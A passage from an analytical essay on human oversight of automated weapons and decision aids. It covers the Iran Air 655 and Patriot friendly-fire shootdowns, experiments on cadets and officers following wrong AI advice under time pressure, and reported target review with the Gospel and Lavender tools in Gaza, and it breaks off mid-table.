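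The best record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then the country's most senior military officer. His review lets readers compare what the equipment recorded with what the crew believed.

| | What the equipment recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
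| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet at the time of firing | Descending |
| Transponder code | Mode III from the airliner, and at least one military Mode II reading, possibly from another aircraft | The airliner was sending a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing that settled it | F-14 |
| Position | 3 or 4 miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor | Unusually far from the centre for an airliner |

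The transponder error probably came from a setting that an operator had to move by hand. When he first queried the aircraft, he aimed the equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it flew away. If he didn't keep moving it, he could have picked up the code of a military aircraft at the airport and attributed it to the airliner.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Rogers got correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, when an operator wrongly reported that it was descending. Three others shared his belief, though perhaps not independently, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The investigators never established how accurate data had turned into a false report, but the displays may have contributed. Crowe recommended that the large shared screen show whether an aircraft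 was ascending or descending, which suggests that during a gunfight the crew had to work this out by comparing successive readings.

The airliner was approaching at 5 or 6 miles a minute, and Rogers wanted to act before it came much closer than 10 miles. A pause at 15 miles could therefore have lasted only about a minute, but that was long enough for a second person to read out the altitude. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm or reject such reports in future, particularly when the captain was about to fire.

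Crowe doubted that reading the altitude correctly would have saved the airliner. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and an attacker at 13,000 feet could still have reached the ship. If he was right, the crew's default assumption mattered more than their misreading of the altitude, because only positive evidence that the aircraft was harmless would have stopped the captain. The Navy had a reason for this default, since an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and commanders then got revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

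Crowe was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had first told the public the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, two claims the inquiry found to be false. He also concluded that Rogers had acted properly and that Iran bore the main responsibility. The Navy disciplined no one. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to change the displays and to test Aegis operators' psychological readiness for combat.

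The crew misread accurate data about altitude, but they had no correct identification from the computer to reject. According to Crowe's review, Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft, and the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. Two later accounts contradict the review. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of West Point cadets, repeats this and uses the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, as if the crew had refused to believe the computer.

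### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. The semi-automatic mode is an approval design: the system identifies a target but does not fire until an operator authorises it. The automatic mode is a veto design: the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

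Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it can misclassify friendly aircraft as threats. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found that its software handled ambiguous cases badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode. But people are too slow to manage every step of engaging a ballistic missile. The Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and came to rely on it.

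It is uncertain how long a Patriot operator has to veto a shot. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, estimate about 15 seconds. Pilots in the simulator studies that Cardosi and colleagues reviewed took 8 to 11 seconds to begin responding to an urgent alert. If Patriot operators are about as fast, they have 4 to 7 seconds left to ask another unit what it can see. The crew that shot down a British Tornado had about one minute, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The two figures need not conflict, because that crew seems to have been deciding whether to launch, not whether to veto a launch already under way.

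### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time. As it began to descend, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When no reply came, the crew fired, killing both airmen.

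The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that was not indicated in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

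The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. A short slow-down would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, but it could have been fatal to the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement but listed those rules among the causes.

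### A pause that ended in a launch

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders introduced a slow-down by having units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people time to check again before firing.

On April 2, 2003, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile in the air, the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

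The standby order delayed the launch but left the automatic mode on, so an order to end the delay was also permission to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate firing command would have prevented the confusion, but it would also have delayed the response to a real missile.

Investigators placed more of the blame on individuals than Hawley does. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The investigation's published summary didn't detail the violations, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. Even if someone did break a rule, the safeguard was badly designed, because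 it turned an order to prepare into a launch.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so even very rare mistakes could make up a large share of the shots:

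share of shots that are mistaken = flights × chance of a mistake per flight ÷ (flights × chance of a mistake per flight + real missiles)

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights, but these made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If it had made one such mistake per 1,000 flights, 82% of its engagements would have been mistakes.

Crews who fired on Patriot's warnings were therefore right 9 times out of 11, so they had some reason to trust them. Rejecting every warning would have let all nine missiles through. Crews needed a way to tell the two false warnings from the rest, and the board found three reasons this was difficult. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically,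 and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

The poor communication also put Patriot batteries at risk from friendly aircraft. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot got a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery.

### Training people to doubt the system

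The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that more control is enough. He writes that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the operators don't know when to intervene. A policy that requires human control can therefore fail to provide it, even with a person at the console.

Hawley says that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because Patriot's reputation from the war had made it complacent. The Army trained crews through rote drills and judged them by whether they followed the steps. Hawley had warned about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not impartial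 about his own warning, but the British inquiry made similar criticisms of the training.

Longer training would not solve the attention problem. An Army general described the operator's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley believes people are so bad at this kind of monitoring that it may be unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He still supports high automation against a large missile attack, because operators who checked every shot could be overwhelmed.

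The first changes were drastic. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort to avoid batteries operating on their own. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

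The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and Hawley reports that crews in operational tests still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly in situations they had not practised. The British inquiry also led to changes in the aircraft. The commander of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed its findings, recommended testing every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure.

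### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Patriot and Aegis can both identify targets, recommend shots and fire automatically unless an operator intervenes. The CSET report by Kahn and colleagues argues that the Army and Navy taught people to use them in opposite ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify a target, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and warned them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

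The contrast is useful but limited. Patriot was reportedly in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so an operator had to confirm each mistaken shot. Requiring approval did not help when the operator approved whatever the system recommended.

Giving people the decision does not necessarily make them slower to fire. Under a 1991 Navy training manual quoted in the report, sailors must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not send the correct identification. The Vincennes crew had made that assumption in 1988. A system that fires unless an operator vetoes it will fire when the operator runs out of time, and a human crew given this instruction will do the same.

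The three shootdowns don't show which approach is safer. The Tornado and the F/A-18 were shot down because of false classifications, and Flight 655 because of false human reports. A Navy crew reviewing the Tornado's track might have noticed it was an aircraft, or might have fired because it did not identify itself. More recent experience gives the Navy little reason for confidence. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely.

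### Fifteen minutes to choose a nuclear strike

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH) used virtual reality to study a decision made at a much higher level than Petrov's. Participants played the US president after early-warning systems reported incoming nuclear missiles. They had 15 minutes to respond, and the available retaliatory strikes would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

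From September to December 2021, the researchers ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They recorded what participants did and interviewed them afterwards. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), named after the card that carries a president's nuclear codes, contains the transcripts.

In an article reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said most people chose one of the three retaliatory options and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. The researchers concluded, in a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, that the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would weigh the options rationally during an attack.

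A nuclear launch is formally an approval design, so a president can prevent one by doing nothing. Yet few participants did so, perhaps because the scenario presented the decision as a choice between strikes. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* summarises another experiment that supports this explanation. Many people chose not to launch when "no launch" was a listed option, but most chose some form of retaliation when it was missing. A designer could add that option to a president's list without using any of the 15 minutes.

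The simulation cannot give a catch rate, because choosing to retaliate is not the same as failing to notice a false alarm. Its published descriptions mention no comparison group with unlimited time, so the effect of the deadline is uncertain. Participants may have retaliated because they thought deterrence required it, and might have done the same with a day to think. They also knew that nobody would die. A real president, knowing that people could die, might be more cautious, or might be more frightened and less able to think.

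### Alarms that nobody hears about

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often people handle alarms correctly. Suppose officers face 1,000 false alarms, reject 990 and act on 10. If the public hears about all 10 disasters but only 1 in 99 of the rejections, it will know of 10 failures and 10 successes. Officers will seem to reject 50% of false alarms when they actually reject 99%.

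Secrecy can distort the record in the other direction, because an army that hides its mistakes and celebrates the officers who averted disaster makes its people look more reliable than they are. Flight 655 could not be hidden, because 290 civilians had died, whereas Petrov's decision stayed secret for years. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release the findings on the F/A-18.

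False overrides are even harder to count. The United States has never launched a nuclear attack on Russia or the Soviet Union, so an officer in Petrov's job who dismissed every warning unread would have a perfect record. But air defence crews do face real attacks. The Stark's crew did not fire on the Iraqi jet that attacked the ship, and 37 sailors died. Studying only wrongful shootdowns leaves out cases like this and makes waiting look safer than it is.

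## Experiments with soldiers and military decision aids

Experiments with soldiers avoid the secrecy and hindsight that distort the record of real alarms. In the most direct test, Belgian cadets and officers followed bad AI advice, but no more under a shorter time limit. This would be good news for anyone who relies on soldiers to stop a machine's mistakes, but it conflicts with several of the civilian experiments described earlier, and some of the possible explanations for it would not apply in a war.

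### Fifteen seconds or four

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. Each trial described a possible target and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure, and participants chose whether to attack. They had 15 seconds in half the trials and 4 seconds in the rest. In some trials, an AI recommended a decision after participants had reviewed the details.

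Participants attacked in 95.8% of trials where an attack was clearly justified and 1.8% of trials where it was clearly wrong. They attacked in 60.3% of the moral dilemmas, where an attack might kill civilians and holding back might lead to allied deaths. The researchers reported no significant effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked.

Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 when they had the AI. The average was 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with 4 seconds. Salatino and colleagues saw the lower ratings under the shorter limit as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance, but people can feel less responsible for a decision without deciding any differently.

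The attack figures may also leave out some failures. If a participant didn't answer in time, the next trial began, and the paper does not report how often this happened. A real operator who runs out of time has failed, even if their other decisions were good. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis of attacks seems to have covered only about 28 of the 36 participants.

That paper did not separate good AI advice from bad. A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, describes a drone task with cadets and officers in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants with the AI were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but high time pressure did not increase this effect. Time pressure alone did not significantly change their moral decisions either.

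To choose the scenarios, the researchers had five military officers rate 128 situations, from which they took 15 clear cases for attacking, 15 clear cases against and 55 moral dilemmas. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each dilemma, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, these five chose to attack 20% of the time. If that figure refers to the 15 dilemmas kept, exactly one of the five would have attacked in each.

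The earlier paper also used sets of 15 trials of each type, so the scenarios were probably the same. If so, its participants attacked in the dilemmas three times as often as the officers did. When cadets and experts differ this much, nobody can confidently call the AI's advice on a dilemma right or wrong, so the clear cases are a better test of automation bias. The two papers may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

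In the same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants received advice from either an aggressive or a conservative AI, and the advice affected their choices in morally difficult situations. More surprisingly, according to the preprint, time pressure doesn't increase this influence.

### West Point cadets and the public

The largest test of whether soldiers resist bad advice better than civilians comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After answering, the cadets usually got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task, were aged 25 or under, and had some university education.

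| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (paper's text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer after advice (paper's tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier trials with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

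Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the switching rates in their text and tables differ, but cadets switched much less often by either count. The last row is the most useful because it leaves out trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggested that military education and experience with AI might be the reason, though they said they could not prove it.

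A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, and the public scored 52%, so they had barely learned the task. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from only five trials is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference.

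The groups differed in other ways too. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had started using AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. Their argument is good for the recognition task but weaker for trust in AI. Cadets knew more about AI and were less likely to believe it was more accurate than humans. But in the researchers' model, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which is some evidence that AI education did not protect the cadets. A better test would give the training to a random half of a class and compare the halves.

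The advice was also right only half of the time in a task with two possible answers, so anyone with some skill did best to ignore it. Participants didn't know this, and the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as tested and 4.6% of those from the others. The public barely distinguished between them (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets responded sensibly to the descriptions, which is a point in favour of their training, although a false claim of extensive testing would presumably have influenced them too.

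Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not reduce algorithm aversion. The 45% is probably a result of their counting method, which treated advice as followed only if a participant switched to match it. With five easier trials per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

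If so, the study does not measure false overrides. The same rule makes the rates for wrong advice too low, because cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch their answers.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds, but the researchers also varied how much of the aircraft was visible, and they did not report results by time limit. They left the harder trials out of the main analysis because participants could not always check the answer.

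### Ninety seconds to change a strike plan

Hurried people may also forget to use a good aid. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* reports the MIT experiment mentioned earlier, in which 16 people, mostly students, matched missiles on ships to missions. They could do this by hand or ask a computer for a plan. The computer's plan always met the strict rules, such as using the right type of warhead, but it usually wasn't the best one.

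Participants had five minutes for each of two scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the mission priorities, leaving 90 seconds to change the plan. The odds of using the computer more often were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Participants' problem-solving strategies and overall performance did not change significantly.

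The new orders created extra work as well as a tight deadline, so people may have asked for help because they had more to do. With 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large change in strategy. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant who scored best in the hurried scenario considered the computer's plan good enough and then adjusted two assignments. Relying on the machine more would probably have helped some of the others.

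### Labels that cadets ignored

Vision AI puts a box and a label, such as "person" or "vehicle", on objects in a video. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian Army, tested whether such labels change decisions to shoot. Cadets played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each 20-second clip, a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

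The labels made no significant difference in the first round, perhaps because cadets could see the objects clearly. The researchers then darkened and blurred the footage for a second group, with the following results:

| Share of correct decisions | Correct labels | No labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

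The paper reports these figures for one of its two sets of clips, but they average out to its overall results for both sets. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out useful or harmful effects. A rough calculation puts the benefit of correct labels over wrong ones between −5 and 11 percentage points with clear footage and between −15 and 9 with blurred footage.

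The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong half the time. Many said they stopped trusting the AI once they saw it make a mistake. But they still needed help. One of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera, and many cadets shot the person holding it. When that person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the chance that a cadet correctly held fire was 32% with clear footage and 20% with blurred footage, according to the researchers' model. A reliable label could have prevented many of these shootings if the cadets had believed it.

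Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that cadets were reluctant to shoot. They reported that, with clear footage, cadets were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. These figures are hard to reconcile with the camera results, and make more sense if they mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. If so, nearly a third of the shots were mistakes, and the cadets were too quick to shoot.

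This experiment also did not test time pressure. Cadets had about 20 seconds for each clip, and some said the clips dragged and they felt no urgency. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the same 81 cadets in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* and warn against hastily concluding that such tools will have no effect in battle.

### Why the shorter limit may not have mattered

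Of these military experiments, only the Belgian ones varied the time limit on its own. Their result could mean that soldiers resist time pressure, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Swaroop and colleagues found a significant rise in overreliance only in their second, larger experiment.

A small experiment can miss a sizable effect of time pressure. Suppose, in a hypothetical experiment, that 36 officers each get five wrong recommendations under each time limit, or 180 per limit, and follow 10% of them when they have plenty of time. If time pressure doubled this to 20%, the experiment would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the increase. If time pressure raised it to 15%, the experiment would probably miss the increase, even though officers would be following 50% more wrong recommendations.

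The preprint suggests that moral decisions are more robust to time pressure than researchers had thought. People may think harder when lives are at stake. But an experiment with civilians shows that serious stakes don't always protect people from bad advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reminded 135 participants that errors could kill children, then showed them a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. Participants had to remember how one image had been marked, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random.

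When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. They had no time limit. Participants who switched had been less confident in their initial answers than those who did not, so uncertainty probably made people defer.

Military training might explain the contrast with the Belgian result, but the Belgian study had no civilian comparison group, and the West Point comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of skill at the task. Officers may also learn, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did, to decide quickly but not to question a machine.

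The most convincing explanation is that the Belgian participants could easily spot the AI's errors. Even if every mistake on the clearly justified attacks in the 2025 experiment had happened under the 4-second limit, participants would still have been right about those attacks roughly 92% of the time under that limit. Four seconds was evidently enough for the easy cases, so an extra 11 seconds could not improve accuracy much. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had seen each image for only 0.65 seconds and could not check the robot's answer, so unlimited time did not help them.

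This explanation also fits the civilian experiments in which hurrying did harm. Swaroop and colleagues' participants had to check the AI against a list of rules, and Tatasciore and Loft's had to compare several vehicles, so a shorter limit could cut their checking short. A deadline should matter most when it is close to the time a proper check takes. Researchers could test this by giving officers errors that take 2, 10 or 30 seconds to find and varying the time limit for each. If the explanation is right, an officer might reliably reject an attack on an empty field in 4 seconds but miss an out-of-date address that takes two minutes to look up.

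### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people are tired. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that battlefield situations can last for hours and recommend longer experiments. Officers may miss an obvious error at the end of a night shift that they would spot in the first ten minutes.

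The participants also did not get used to an accurate machine. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, notes that most earlier research on machines and moral choices examined only short interactions. The Australian labels and the West Point advice were also wrong half of the time, so people had little reason to rely on them. An army would be unlikely to keep using such an inaccurate aid. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Soldiers who have approved hundreds of correct recommendations over several weeks may therefore miss an error that the cadets would have caught.

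The participants also had no commander asking why they were taking so long. In a real headquarters, an officer may doubt a recommendation but hesitate to contradict a superior who accepts it. Similarly, at Halden, operators suspected that a water gauge was wrong, but their supervisor disagreed. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could also require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier following such an order would then accept a wrong recommendation without showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams instead of individuals.

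No one's life depended on the answers in these experiments. West Point cadets got up to 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Real consequences could make people more careful, or more willing to put some of the blame on a machine. Responsibility ratings fell in the Belgian experiment, though only slightly, which suggests that the second possibility deserves study.

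*Black Box Warfare* is the experiment that most closely imitates a real targeting system. In it, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI targeting aid. The abstract, quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and little sign of the automation bias that many people fear. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

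This weakens the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But rejecting more recommendations protects civilians only if the rejected ones include the mistakes. Explanations that make people more willing to accept good advice could also make them more willing to accept bad advice. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more cautious than they would be during a long campaign with many targets to review.

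## Target review in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza offers a rare view of how soldiers review software's recommendations during a long campaign, because many of those involved have talked to journalists. They spoke anonymously, and the Israeli army denies much of what they said. The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence officers used the software tools Gospel and Lavender to find targets in Gaza faster. One officer later said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. By his description, the check was short because he had so little to check, rather than because he had too little time to think.

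### A tool for places and a tool for people

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests places to bomb. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, it uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

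Lavender deals with people, and accounts of it conflict. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, describes a program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The Post's sources said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers can raise a person's score. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

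The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. If he was describing Lavender, it does more than cross-reference intelligence.

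### The army's account of the checks

The IDF (2024) published a detailed account of how officers are supposed to review targets. It describes an approval design with three stages:

1. An intelligence analyst examines the tool's suggestion and the sources behind it, looks for other relevant information, and decides whether the target meets the legal definition.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves or rejects the target.
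3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected military advantage of that particular strike against the expected harm to civilians.

Under these rules, neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate it is, and soldiers may not attack a person solely because Lavender lists them. The IDF says it is "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that officers use them to strike unlawfully. It says the tools reduce mistakes by directing analysts to relevant information. An army spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said analysts had to reach their own conclusions and that the commander's decision was a separate process.

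The protection the first stage gives depends on when the analyst sees Gospel's recommendation. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between that recommendation and a human analyst's. A match is strong evidence only if the analyst reached their conclusion independently. In the luggage-screening experiments, people who saw the machine's advice first coped less well with time pressure than people who made their own assessment first.

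### Where the 20 seconds came from

The +972 investigation relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-assisted targeting. The 20-second figure came from one of them, a senior officer the journalists call B. He said he dealt with dozens of targets a day at that speed and had "zero added value as a human".

The sources said that for alleged junior militants, officers had to check only that the target was male, which B. could do by listening to a voice. The army believed the militant groups had no women in their armed wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. An assessment of civilian harm still had to follow the 20-second check before anyone could bomb the target.

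According to the sources, the army allowed this about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. Some officers defended the arrangement. One said there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

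The 10% error rate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the score officers chose as the threshold, and B. said they lowered it on days when they ran out of targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high threshold marks 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly, and a lower one adds another 10,000, 3,000 of them wrongly. The error rate rises from 5% to 17.5%, and a sample taken before the change would not show the increase. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. The sample was large enough, since with 300 cases chance alone would move the result by only about 3 percentage points either way.

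Later reports have made both figures sound firmer. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's hostile summary of a newer +972 article, gives 20 seconds as the army's average, though that figure is one officer's estimate. It also applies the 10% to the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked at its peak, and concludes that about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The 10% came from a sample taken at one threshold, so it can't give an exact count of errors at another.

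The Guardian published the same testimony, but +972 had shared it with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the two publications should count as one source. The officers disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said that it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If that is right, the bombing was ending just as the army approved the shorter check. Others remembered the list growing after ground troops entered Gaza, a few weeks into the war.

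### What later reporting changed

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and reported that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. Even the shortest review was nine times as long as B.'s. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed support from two pieces of intelligence gathered by people, but two of the Post's sources said the army cut this to one when the war began. Another said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, and a soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions at all.

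The largest set of interviews comes from the New York Times. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing them talk about their role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

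| | Evidence | Length of review | What reviewers had to establish |
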